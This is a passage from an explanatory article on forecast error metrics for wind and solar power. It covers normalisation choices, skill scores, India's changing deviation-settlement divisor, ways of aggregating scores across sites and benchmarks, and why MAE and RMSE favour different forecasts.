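| Celsius | 75% | 10% |
| Fahrenheit | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Kelvin | 0.55% | 0.68% |

The cold town's forecast looks much worse in Celsius, slightly worse in Fahrenheit and better in kelvin. The MAE, the MAE divided by the standard deviation, and the skill score all give the same ranking in every unit, because none of them depends on the scale's zero point.

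An average well above zero can also mislead if the series has a strong trend. Hewamalage and her co-authors complain that some papers and forecasting competitions divide each series by its mean as if that removed the problem of scale. If a product sells 100 units a month in its first year and 900 in its second, with an MAE of 50 units in both, the nMAE (mean) is 10% over the two years, but 50% in the first year and under 6% in the second.

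### When the reference forecast makes no error

A skill score divides by the reference's error, which is zero whenever the reference is perfect. Persistence is perfect whenever output stays constant, as it does for a solar plant at night, a wind farm running at full output through a windy day, or a plant that is out of service. In these cases a model that forecasts 0.01 MW too much has a skill of minus infinity. If the model is perfect too, the error ratio is 0/0. The MASE has the same problem when a series never changes during the fitting period.

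Reference errors near zero are more common than errors of exactly zero, and harder to spot. Suppose that for a 100 MW solar plant in the last hour before dark, the persistence reference has an MAE of 0.05 MW and the model 0.25 MW. The model's skill is −400%, although its error is only 0.25% of capacity. At noon persistence has an MAE of 10 MW and the model 6 MW, so the skill is 40%. The two skills average −180%. Adding up the errors before dividing gives a skill of 1 − 6.25/10.05 = 38%, which describes the model much better, since it is 4 MW better than persistence at noon and only 0.2 MW worse at dusk.

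A better reference forecast is more likely to have an error near zero. Clear-sky persistence, for example, is close to perfect during a cloudless week in a desert. If its error is 5 watts per square metre and the model's is 15, the skill is −200%, though both errors are small compared with the roughly 900 watts per square metre of sunlight that reach the ground at noon.

Dividing the data more finely makes the problem worse. A reference is unlikely to have almost no error over a year, but it easily can over one hour of the day in one month, or over a single forecast. A table of skill by hour of the day should therefore include the reference's error for each hour.

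### What each remedy hides

| Remedy | How it works | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Divide by the plant's rated output | How little the plant produced |
| Standard deviation | Divide by the spread of the observations | The level of the series |
| Floor | Never divide by less than a minimum value | The size of errors relative to output in quiet hours |
| Threshold | Drop hours when output was below a minimum | Over-forecasts in hours when output collapsed |
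| Excluding night | Drop hours without sun | Any output the model forecasts in the dark |
| Summing first | Divide total error by total output or total reference error | Quiet hours and quiet seasons |

Dividing by capacity is the simplest remedy for a power plant, but prices, temperatures and sales have no capacity. Dividing by the standard deviation suits prices and temperatures, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on the zero point. It fails for a constant series, whose standard deviation is zero, and it can make a trivial error look large. If a product's monthly sales average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 5, an MAE of 5 units is 100% of the standard deviation but 0.5% of average sales.

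A floor and a threshold both require someone to choose a number, and the choice can decide the ranking:

| MAPE | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% | 142% |
| Floor at 2% of capacity | 40% | 79% |
| Floor at 5% of capacity | 40% | 42% |
| Floor at 10% of capacity | 40% | 29% |
| Threshold at 5% of capacity | 40% | 22% |

The threshold also biases the results because it selects hours by their outcome. When output is low, the forecast was often too high, as in hour 3 at B, and the threshold removes those hours. Dropping hour 3 changes B's bias from +0.1 MW to −0.03 MW, so a forecast that was too high on average now looks slightly too low. Selecting hours by the forecast causes the opposite bias, because it removes hours when the forecast was too low. For solar power, the height of the sun is a fairer criterion because it depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome.

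Excluding night hours from a solar forecast's evaluation, based on the sun's height, removes the zeros but keeps dawn and dusk, when outputs and reference errors are small. It also hides a real, though easily corrected, fault in any model that forecasts 1 MW at midnight.

Summing before dividing is probably the best default for both percentage errors and skill scores, because one quiet hour then has little influence. However, busy hours dominate the result. A solar model could be useless all winter and still score well over the year, so it makes sense to report each season's total separately. The German wind comparison instead subtracts the reference's error from the model's. This difference doesn't become huge when the reference's error is near zero, but it remains in megawatts or shares of capacity. The next section covers the limits that some benchmarks put on error ratios.

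### India moves from capacity to schedule

In India, the choice of divisor affects what wind and solar generators pay. They submit a schedule, in effect a forecast, of their output for each 15-minute block, and face charges under the Deviation Settlement Mechanism (DSM) when actual output differs too much from it. The regulator, the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC), subtracts the schedule from actual output, so a positive deviation means the plant delivered more than it scheduled.

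Until March 2026 the divisor was the plant's available capacity. In CERC's *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation* (2026), an order of 31 March, the regulator set out how the divisor will move to scheduled generation by 2031:

deviation (%) = 100 × (actual − scheduled) / (X% of available capacity + (100 − X)% of scheduled generation)

At X = 100% the divisor is capacity alone, and at X = 0% it is the schedule alone. Solar plants and wind-solar hybrids have one timetable and wind farms a slower one, because wind is harder to forecast. The last column shows a 100 MW solar plant that schedules 4 MW early in the morning and delivers 6 MW:

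| From 1 April | X, solar and hybrid | X, wind | Deviation of the solar plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 2027 | 90% | 95% | 2.2% |
| 2028 | 75% | 85% | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 55% | 65% | 3.5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2031 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A generator pays no penalty for deviations inside a tolerance band. According to Business Standard's *Stricter DSM rules may cut renewable project IRRs* (2026), that band narrowed on 1 April 2026 from 10% to 5% either way for solar and hybrid plants, and from 15% to 10% for wind. The solar plant in the example stays inside its band until March 2030, is just outside it for a year, and is then at ten times the limit. PSUWatch's *CERC tightens DSM for wind and solar generators* describes X as a tolerance factor, but X changes only the divisor, and the band is set separately.

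The jump comes at the end because any X above zero puts a floor under the divisor. At X = 30%, the divisor for a 100 MW plant can't fall below 30 MW, however small the schedule, but at X = 0% there is no floor. *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission sets trajectory for deviation computation* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA, gives the values of X only up to 2029–30, when the deviation in the example is still a harmless 3.5%.

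The change hardly matters at noon. If the same plant schedules 80 MW and delivers 77 MW, its deviation is −3% of capacity and −3.75% of schedule, both inside the band. From 2031 it could therefore pay for a 2 MW miss at dawn but not for a 3 MW miss at noon.

### The case for and against the schedule

Dividing errors by capacity makes them look small when output is low, which partly explains the regulator's impatience. A 100 MW solar plant that schedules 4 MW and delivers nothing has a deviation of −4%, which is inside its penalty-free band. A 100 MW wind farm can schedule 9 MW, deliver nothing and also pay no penalty. In blocks of low output, neither has a financial reason to forecast well.

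CERC gives other reasons too. Coal and other conventional generators already have their deviations divided by their schedules, and the regulator considers ten years long enough for wind and solar to catch up. Renewables reached a record 51.5% of India's generation mix on 29 July 2025, so moderate percentage errors now add up to large amounts of power. Consumers ultimately pay for the reserves that cover these errors. The state of Tamil Nadu has divided by the schedule since April 2024.

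The regulator also cites figures from Karnataka's dispatch centre for 2024–25. Large deviations occurred more than 60% of the time for wind and about 37% for solar when measured against the schedule, but only 26% and 2.6% when measured against available capacity. The order describes both sets as deviations above 250 MW, which can't be right, because a deviation in megawatts doesn't depend on the divisor. The dispatch centre presumably used a percentage limit. The figures support the regulator's conclusion that the divisor matters, but they don't show which divisor is right.

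The best argument against the change is the regulator's own reason for adopting available capacity in 2015, which was to make the percentage correspond to the physical effect on the grid. That reason still holds, since 2 MW too much at dawn has the same effect on the grid whether the plant had scheduled 4 MW or 80 MW. If the aim is to reduce large misses, a narrower band on capacity targets them more directly, and the regulator has narrowed the band as well.

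Dividing by the schedule also gives generators some control over their own divisor. Scheduling 4 MW and delivering 6 MW is a 50% deviation, while scheduling 6 MW and delivering 4 MW is a 33% deviation. This reverses the MAPE's bias because the divisor is the forecast, not the observation. A generator that wants the smallest percentage would therefore schedule high, though the charges for delivering too much or too little may create the opposite incentive.

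### Very small schedules

The Southern Regional Power Committee, which coordinates the grid in southern India, warned the regulator that with X at zero, schedules may become very small, and errors very high, around the times when solar output starts or stops. It proposed keeping X at 5% after March 2031 or setting a minimum for the divisor.

Keeping X at 5% would make the divisor in the example 8.8 MW and the deviation 23%, which is less than half of 50% but still far outside the band. A miss of 2 MW falls inside a 5% band only if the divisor is at least 40 MW. A floor that high would put most early-morning and late-afternoon misses inside the band, much as dividing by capacity does now.

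CERC adopted neither proposal. Its order reduces X to 0% on 1 April 2031 and sets no minimum divisor. CERC directed the National Load Despatch Centre, which runs the national grid, to consult the regional committees and prepare a procedure for blocks with very small schedules, but set no deadline. Until that procedure exists, nobody can calculate what a solar plant will owe for missing its schedule at dawn in 2031.

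Anoop Singh of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proposes a different remedy in *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation*. He would replace the schedule in the divisor with a benchmark based on the plant's recent output. For each block, the benchmark averages actual generation over three or five neighbouring blocks, and then over the previous two or three days. The generator can't change this divisor, at least for that day, and the benchmark helps when a cloudy morning follows sunny ones. It doesn't help much at dawn, because output was also close to zero at dawn on the previous days. If the benchmark in the example were 5 MW, the deviation would be 40%.

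The regulator recommends pooling as a remedy. Several plants that feed the same substation can settle their deviations together, so that some of the errors cancel. The research organisation Prayas Energy Group estimated that pooling could reduce penalties by 30% to 65%, especially at X = 100%, but that the benefit falls quickly once X drops below 60%. Pooling solar plants with wind farms would also raise the schedule at dawn, since the wind may be blowing, but pooling solar plants only with each other would not, because the sun rises on all of them at about the same time.

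### What it may cost, and the court case

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The ratings agency Crisil expects that unmanaged deviations could lower a project's internal rate of return, a standard measure of annual profitability, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, Business Standard reports. The National Solar Energy Federation of India told the regulator that the return could fall by about 5.5 points for solar and hybrid projects and 24 points for wind if losses reached 11% and 48% of revenue, respectively. Crisil has less at stake, so its figure is probably the safer guide. The regulator also started from thin evidence, a simulation by the grid operator of 16 plants over 41 weeks. Developers objected to the small sample. The regulator replied that the plants' forecasts ranged from poor to excellent and that Prayas had found a similar pattern in data covering over 70% of the relevant capacity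 in two regions.

The transition may not matter for future projects, because they will start under the stricter rules. An amendment in force since 31 August 2026 puts them under the same deviation charges as conventional sellers (Energetica India, *CERC Brings Future Wind-Solar Sellers Under General Seller Deviation Rules*, 2026; Mercom India, *New Wind, Solar Projects to Face Same Deviation Charges as General Sellers*, 2026). The May draft applied this to projects bid from 1 January 2027 or commissioned from 1 January 2029 (Power Line, *CERC notifies draft CERC (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) (Third Amendment)*, 2026). India's renewable energy ministry objected to the draft, arguing that weather-dependent output should not have the same rules as thermal or hydro plants and warning that developers would build the risk into their prices (Ojha, *India's MNRE pushes for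 separate DSM rules for PV and wind projects*, 2026). Prayas (2026) asked the regulator to clarify which tolerance bands would apply to the new projects and whether they could still pool.

The courts may still change this. Three industry associations have challenged the 2024 regulations, which the order is based on, in the Delhi High Court. The court has not stopped the regulator from making rules, but interim orders bar the regulator from taking coercive steps against the petitioners. In its order of 31 March, CERC accepts that enforcement depends on the outcome of the case and promises no coercive action while the interim orders last.

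A related case shows how little protection this can give in practice. In *Indian Wind Power Association & Ors vs Union Of India* (Delhi High Court, 30 September 2026), wind farms in Andhra Pradesh are challenging the earlier 2022 regulations. Two petitioners complained that, despite interim orders in their favour, the state's dispatch centre had demanded payment of their outstanding charges and then cleared only part of their capacity to use the grid, a week at a time. The dispatch centre cited persistent over-scheduling and a threat to grid security. The judgment deals with their application to enforce the interim orders, not with whether the regulations are valid.

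## How should scores from many sites and lead times be combined?

A skill score against persistence describes one site at one lead time, but most evaluations cover many sites and many lead times. Even with two sites, the combined score depends on the method. Site A's forecasts removed 40% of persistence's MAE and site B's removed 56%. Three common ways of combining these results give three different answers:

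| Method | Calculation | Skill | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the errors first | 1 − (7.5 + 0.35) / (12.5 + 0.80) | 41.0% | 94% |
| Average the two skills | (40% + 56.25%) / 2 | 48.1% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of the error ratios | 1 − √(0.60 × 0.4375) | 48.8% | 50% |

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

Adding up the errors from both sites before calculating the skill gives the share of persistence's total error, in megawatt-hours, that the forecasts removed. This combined skill is an average of the two sites' skills, weighted by persistence's error at each site. Persistence had an MAE of 12.5 MW at A and 0.8 MW at B, so A gets 12.5/13.3 = 94% of the weight. The combined skill suits a company that owns both farms and pays for every megawatt-hour of error. It shows very little about B, because even perfect forecasts there would raise the combined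 skill only to 43.6%.

Averaging the skill scores across sites gives the expected skill at a site picked at random. A supplier that sells forecasts to farms of all sizes might prefer this average because it counts small and large customers equally. The geometric mean also counts sites equally, but it averages the factors by which the errors shrink.

It is also defensible to divide each farm's errors by its capacity before averaging, which gives a skill of 46.3%, with 61% of the weight on A. If the owner sells the two farms' output as one block, only the error in the total matters, and errors of opposite sign cancel. Persistence was too high at A and too low at B in hour 4, so its MAE for the total was 12.9 MW instead of 13.3 MW. The forecasts' errors never cancelled, so the skill for the total is 39.1%. An "average skill" reported without its method could be any of these.

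### Why averaging ratios favours the reference

Suppose forecast X has half of forecast Y's error at one site and twice Y's error at another. X's error ratios against Y are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so X looks 25% worse than Y. But Y's ratios against X are 2 and 0.5, so Y also looks 25% worse than X. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 either way, so the two forecasts score equally.

The plain average favours whichever forecast is the reference, because error ratios, like skill scores, are limited in one direction only. It can also make the ranking depend on the reference. Here are errors in MW at two sites for X, Y and two possible references:

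| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 1 |
| Reference P | 2 | 4 |
| Reference Q | 4 | 2 |

With P as the reference, the average error ratio is 0.5 for forecast X and 0.625 for forecast Y, so X ranks first. With Q as the reference, the two averages swap and Y ranks first. The geometric mean is 0.5 in all four cases. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the forecast's errors divided by that of the reference's errors, so changing the reference multiplies every model's score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. Summing the errors before dividing also keeps the ranking the same, because every model's total is divided by the same reference total.

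Fleming and Wallace (1986) made this argument about computers in *How not to lie with statistics*. Engineers were timing several programs on each computer, dividing by a reference computer's times and averaging the ratios, so the choice of reference could change which computer ranked first. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) applied the argument to forecasting in a study of sales forecasts that company staff had adjusted by hand. They recommended the geometric mean of the MAE ratios, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts. If site A had eight forecasts and site B had four, with the same MAEs as before, the combined ratio would be 0.6^(2/3) × 0.4375^(1/3) = 0.54, a skill of 46%.

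The geometric mean can also mislead. Suppose persistence has an error of 10 MW at each of two farms, and a model has errors of 5 MW at one and 20 MW at the other. The geometric mean of the error ratios is 1, which implies zero skill, but the total error has risen from 20 to 25 MW. If both farms have the same owner, the plain average of the ratios, 1.25, is the right answer. Fleming and Wallace accept this point and recommend adding up the raw results whenever the total is meaningful.

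The geometric mean is also very sensitive to ratios near zero. If a model's error is 1% of the reference's at one site and 20% above the reference's at nine others, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.74, a skill of 26%, while the arithmetic mean is 1.08, a skill of −8%. An error of zero at one site would give a skill of 100% regardless of the other nine.

### The pooling trap

Errors can safely be summed across sites, but using the same climatological average as the reference for every site can make the skill score misleading. Suppose observations average 10 at one site and 30 at another, with a standard deviation of 2 at both. A forecast that repeats each site's own average has an MSE of 4 at each site, the same as that site's climatology, so its skill is zero.

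Pooling both sites' data and using the overall average of 20 as the reference gives a reference MSE of 4 + 10² = 104, which is the variance within the sites plus the squared distance of each site's average from 20. The same forecast now has a skill of 1 − 4/104 = 96%, because it predicts higher values at one site than at the other. A forecast that halves the MSE at both sites, which is a real achievement, scores 98%, only two points more than the useless forecast.

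Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that combining sites with different climates can overstate skill in many of the scores that weather forecasters use. They mainly considered forecasts of the probability of events such as rain. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another. Always forecasting the local frequency has a mean square error of 0.09 in both towns, while always forecasting the pooled frequency of 50% has one of 0.25. The local forecast therefore has a skill of 64% relative to the pooled one, even though it uses no information about the day's weather. In a conference paper, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, they describe the effect as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data is absent from each of the groups.

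Seasons cause the same problem as sites. If a town's temperature averages 0 °C in winter and 20 °C in summer, with a standard deviation of 4 °C around each, a forecast of the seasonal average has 86% skill against the yearly average. The effect is smaller for wind farms when output is expressed as a share of capacity. With capacity factors of 25% and 45% and a standard deviation of 30% of capacity at each farm, a forecast that only gives each farm's average has 10% skill against the average of both farms, which is still more than many new models gain over old ones.

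The remedy is to calculate the reference separately for each site and season before adding up the squared errors. In the first example, the reference's MSE is then 4 at both sites and the skill is correctly zero. De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, handle British regions and American cities this way. They divide each series' MSE by its variance around its own mean, average these ratios with equal weights, and then take the square root. It is easy to use the pooled mean by accident, because a standard R² function does so if given all the sites at once. Persistence avoids this mistake because it uses no average.

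### Averaging over lead times

Errors usually grow with lead time, so the longest lead times dominate any total. Take two models and persistence, with RMSEs in MW:

| | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4 | 20 |
| Model M | 5 | 10 |
| Model N | 3.2 | 14 |

M has a skill of −25% at one hour and 50% at 24 hours, while N has 20% and 30%. Their combined skill depends on the method:

| Method | Model M | Model N |
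|---|---|---|
| Average the two skills | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of the error ratios | 20.9% | 25.2% |
| Average the RMSEs, then divide | 37.5% | 28.3% |
| Average the MSEs, take the root, then divide | 45.2% | 29.6% |

N scores better under the methods that count both lead times equally, and M scores better under the two that count megawatts of error. A trader who sells tomorrow's output needs the 24-hour forecast and should choose M regardless of the average score. An operator balancing the grid for the next hour should choose N.

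The last two rows differ because the average of several RMSEs is not the RMSE of all the forecasts together. By the same algebra that links the RMSE to the MAE,

average MSE = (average RMSE)² + variance of the RMSEs

For M, the average MSE is 62.5 MW², which is the square of the average RMSE (56.25) plus the variance of the RMSEs (6.25). The root of the average MSE is therefore 7.9 MW, while the average RMSE is 7.5 MW. The root of the average MSE is never smaller than the average RMSE, and the gap grows as the groups' RMSEs become more uneven. A calm day with an RMSE of 1 MW and a stormy one with 9 MW have an average RMSE of 5 MW, but the RMSE over both days is 6.4 MW. Two papers can therefore report different RMSEs for the same forecasts if one averaged the daily values. The MAE doesn't have this problem if each group is weighted by its number of forecasts.

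The number of lead times also affects a plain average. In an hourly forecast for the next 48 hours, the first six hours get only an eighth of the weight, because they contain six of the 48 lead times. Scaled errors such as the MASE don't correct for this if they divide the error at every lead time by the same one-step error.

An average over lead times can also hide which model is best at each one. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 forecasting methods at short, medium and long lead times. It scored them by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the MAE to probabilistic forecasts, divided by the CRPS of a seasonal reference, so lower is better. At short lead times Chronos-Large, a pretrained model from Amazon, scored 0.59 and PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, scored 0.63. At long lead times PatchTST scored 0.44 and Chronos-Large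 0.62. Newer models have since overtaken both.

### From dollar weights to equal weights

Benchmarks for general forecasting models combine results from series as different as shop sales and server traffic. By contrast, the M5 competition of 2020 could weight its series by money because they were all daily sales from one retailer, Walmart. It divided each series' RMSE by the typical day-to-day change in that series' past, then weighted the results by dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data. It also gave equal weight to each of 12 levels of detail, from one product in one shop up to total sales, so the single series of total sales counted as much as all 30,490 series for individual products in individual shops combined.

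Dollar weights make no sense across unrelated datasets, so later benchmarks mostly use the geometric mean. GIFT-Eval covers about 144,000 series from 23 datasets, arranged in 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, frequency and lead time. Its reference is the seasonal form of persistence, usually called the seasonal naive forecast. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), which adds written context to the benchmark, spells out the steps:

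1. Average the scaled errors within each group of forecasts.
2. Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's average for the same group.
3. Take the geometric mean of the ratios over all groups.

*GIFT-Eval* originally ranked models by their average rank over the 97 tasks, so that no single dataset would skew the result. According to *t0* (2026), the current overall score is the geometric mean of the 97 ratios.

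Each GIFT-Eval task counts equally, however many series it contains. The yearly and quarterly data have about 47,000 series, a third of the total, but make up only two of the 97 tasks. The 22 series with a value every ten seconds make up six, because they come from two datasets with three lead times each. A model that is excellent at yearly forecasts therefore gains almost nothing from that. Weighting by size instead lets a large dataset dominate the average. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses the geometric mean for GIFT-Eval but weights by dataset size for a collection of four older competitions. One of them, M4, has 100,000 series, so it almost entirely determines that average.

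Summing errors within each series and taking the geometric mean across series is now common. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this for its datasets, as does *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European electricity markets. *EnergyBench* adds up each model's errors over all days for one series, such as Belgian wind power, before dividing by the reference's total, so that one calm day can't dominate the result. It then weights every series equally, so eastern Denmark's wind power counts as much as Germany's. Genov and colleagues state that this measures performance across forecasting problems, not where most energy is at stake.

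### Limits on the error ratios

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use 100 tasks from energy, retail, health and other fields, with one skill score for each model:

skill = 1 − geometric mean of the error ratios, each limited to between 0.01 and 100

The reference is again the seasonal naive forecast. The limits stop a near-perfect or very poor result on one task from dominating the score. With 100 tasks, a ratio of 0.01 on one of them lowers the geometric mean by 4.5%, and a ratio of 100 raises it by 4.7%. The limits are much less effective in a small benchmark, since a single ratio of 0.01 among four tasks lowers the mean by 68%. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) adopts the same limits but uses persistence as the reference.

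With these limits, two models with ratios of 0.01 and 0.001 on a task get the same score, although one has ten times the error of the other. Once a ratio reaches a limit, the ranking is also no longer independent of the reference, as Shchur and colleagues acknowledge. Such extreme ratios should be rare with a sensible reference, and when one occurs it is probably due more to the reference than to the model.

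Shchur and colleagues also checked whether the most common fields and frequencies drove their ranking. They gave each of the seven fields the same total weight, then did the same for six frequency groups. They describe the rankings as nearly identical, and the top three models stay the same, but some lower-ranked models change places. With equal task weights, CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, has 23.0% skill and a combination of statistical models has 20.7%. With equal weights for the frequency groups, CatBoost has 20.5% and the combination has 23.2%.

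### Counting wins

Another way to combine scores is to ignore the size of the errors and count how often each model beats the others. The average rank, the win rate (the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins) and the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, are versions of this idea. Shchur and colleagues prove that all three give the same order when every model has a result on every task. With M models,

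win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so a win rate of 91.4% among 21 models means an average rank of 2.7.

One huge error can't distort a win rate, but a win rate also hides huge errors. In *fev-bench*, AutoETS, an automatic version of a classical statistical method, has a win rate of 33.0% for probabilistic forecasts, against 19.6% for the seasonal naive forecast. Its skill score is −26.8%, so it ranks clearly above the seasonal naive forecast by win rate and clearly below it by skill. A model would get about that skill score if its error were 5% lower than the reference's on 90 tasks and 17 times the reference's on ten. The skill score is the better guide here for someone to whom the worst forecasts matter most.

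When models differ only slightly, the one with the lowest combined error can have a poor average rank. In the sales data of GIFT-Eval's 2024 results, a neural network called TFT had the lowest combined CRPS, 0.364, and Google's TimesFM had 0.365. But TFT's average rank was 8.0, compared with 2.75 for TimesFM. Many models had almost the same error, so a slightly higher error could drop a model several places.

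Average ranks also depend on which other models take part. If only X and Y compete, and X wins two tasks and Y wins a third, X's average rank is 1.33 and Y's is 1.67. If two more models enter and finish behind both on the first two tasks but between Y and X on the third, X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.0, while Y's average stays at 1.67. Y now ranks ahead of X, although neither model's forecasts have changed. Developers can cause this unintentionally by entering several near-identical versions of a model.

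The way scores are combined can affect research conclusions. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya, 2026) compares versions of the same forecasting model trained with six ways of normalising the input data, rather than the errors. It combines the results over many datasets and lead times by average rank and by the skill score from *fev-bench*. Two of the six methods, which rescale each series by the mean and spread of its whole input window, were in the middle by average rank but among the worst by skill score. This is probably because they did much worse than the other methods in the cases they lost, which ranks can't show. The best method by skill score was also one of the two leaders by rank, so the practical recommendation didn't change.

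Similarly, in the first 32 days of EnergyBench, a decision-tree model trained on weather forecasts beat the grid operators' own forecasts in only 44% of the daily contests on wind and solar power, but its total error was about the same as theirs. It presumably lost many contests narrowly and won some by a wide margin.

### Missing forecasts and unequal sets

All these methods assume that every model is scored on the same cases, and the combined scores can mislead when that isn't true. In EnergyBench, grid operators' forecasts issued before the market closes exist for only 8 of the 22 series, and their combined error ratio is 0.378. Fourteen of the 40 ranked models have a lower ratio, so the operators look mediocre. But half of the operators' eight series are for electricity demand, compared with four of the 22 in the full set. Demand follows a regular weekly pattern, so the reference, last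 week's value, is already good and every model's ratio is high. On the wind and solar series that both forecast, the best single pretrained models had 16% to 22% more error than the operators. Genov and colleagues therefore leave the operators out of the overall ranking.

Benchmarks also need a rule for models that fail, for example by crashing or running out of time. EnergyBench leaves a failed model out of that day's contest. This is fair only because the benchmark's own staff run every model, so nobody can skip a difficult day on purpose. Shchur and colleagues instead give a failed model the reference's score, which is a skill of zero. This hurts a model that usually scores 40% but helps one that would have done worse than the reference. Predico, a platform where companies submit renewable power forecasts, gives a missing forecast the 75th percentile of that day's errors, so skipping a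 day counts about the same as a poor forecast.

### Reporting the parts

Some evaluators don't combine scores into a single number. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, requires each model to pass a set of basic tests, then gives a separate skill score for each variable, such as temperature or sea ice, with no overall rank. This makes sense because simulating sea ice well can't make up for simulating rainfall badly. However, one of the paper's tables does list the models in order of their average skill.

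For wind and solar forecasts, a short table of skill by site and lead time, with the reference's error beside each skill, is more useful than any average. A reader can then add up the errors or take a geometric mean, depending on the decision. If there are too many sites for a table, the median skill and the number of sites where the forecast did worse than the reference fit on one line. In a long enough table, some scores will look impressive by luck. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) recommends confidence bands that hold for all the skill scores at once, since intervals meant for a single comparison are usually too narrow when there are many.

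## Can the choice between MAE and RMSE decide which forecast wins?

Yes. The MAE rewards a forecast of the middle outcome and the RMSE rewards a forecast of the average outcome, and these can be far apart. Suppose a wind farm will deliver either nothing, with probability 60%, or 10 MW, with probability 40%. The expected scores in MW are:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
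| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

A forecast of 0 MW wins on MAE and a forecast of 4 MW wins on RMSE, even though the two forecasters may agree completely about the probabilities. The farm will never deliver 4 MW, but RMSE favours that forecast because it is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes.

### Median and mean

Call the forecast x and the unknown outcome Y, with mean m. The MSE splits into squared bias and variance, as in the first section, and the bias here is x − m, so

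expected squared error = (x − m)² + variance of Y

The expected squared error of a forecast x is (x − m)² plus the variance of the outcome, where m is the outcome's mean. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when x = m, so forecasting the mean minimises the expected squared error. In the example the mean is 4 and the variance is 24, so forecasting 4 gives an MSE of 24 and forecasting 0 gives 16 + 24 = 40.

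For the absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a tiny step d. The error grows by d if the outcome is at or below the forecast and shrinks by d if it is above, so

expected change = d × [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

Moving the forecast towards the side with more than half of the probability lowers the MAE, so the best forecast by MAE is the median, which has half the probability on each side. In the example, 60% of the probability is at 0, so each megawatt added to the forecast raises the MAE by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 MW.

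The median can also jump after a small change in probability. If output will be either 0 or 10 MW and the probability of 10 MW rises from 49% to 51%, the best forecast by MAE goes from 0 to 10 MW, while the best by RMSE moves only from 4.9 to 5.1 MW.

Dividing by capacity, mean output or a reference's error doesn't change which forecast is best, because the divisor is fixed. The median is therefore best for nMAE, MASE and the MAE skill score, and the mean is best for nRMSE, R² and the RMSE skill score. MAE and RMSE agree when the possible outcomes are spread evenly around the mean. Outcomes for wind power, sunshine and sales often aren't, because they can't go below zero and sometimes go very high.

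Medians, unlike means, don't generally add up across farms. Take two independent farms, each with the probabilities above. The median is 0 at each, but their total is 0 with probability 36%, 10 MW with probability 48% and 20 MW with probability 16%, so the median of the total is 10 MW. Adding the forecasts that minimise MAE at each farm gives a regional forecast of 0, which has an MAE of 8 MW, while a forecast of 10 MW would have an MAE of 5.2 MW. The mean is 4 MW at each farm and 8 MW for the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) concludes that companies that want their shop-level forecasts to sum to the national one should judge those forecasts by squared error, unless the possible outcomes are symmetric.

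### When the better forecaster loses

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset price and three people forecasting it. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Nobody would call the pessimist skilled, but the scores are:

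| | MSE | MAE | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist has a slightly lower MAE because forecasting the median minimises expected MAE, and the price is usually small but occasionally huge, so its median is less than half its mean. The last column divides each error by the forecast, as India's grid rules will from 2031, which gives the optimist an advantage for forecasting high.

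If the statistician had been told in advance that the measure would be MAE, they could have used the same knowledge to forecast the median and score 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. Gneiting therefore argues that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure beforehand or name the target, such as the mean or the median, and then use a measure that is *consistent* with it. A measure is consistent with a target if forecasting that target gives the lowest expected score.

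The ranking of real forecasts can also depend on the measure. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, forecast the next day's solar output at a small car-charging site in Southampton with a weighted combination of five models. Their reference was a form of smart persistence that adjusts the previous day's behaviour for the target day's sunlight. In the test that trained only on earlier data, the combination had an RMSE of 194.3 watts against the reference's 199.7, a skill of +2.7%. Its MAE was 44.8% of the energy delivered, against the reference's 44.0%, a skill of −1.8%. The differences are small and come from a single site, but a paper that reported only RMSE would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that reported only MAE.

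### Three models of one wind farm

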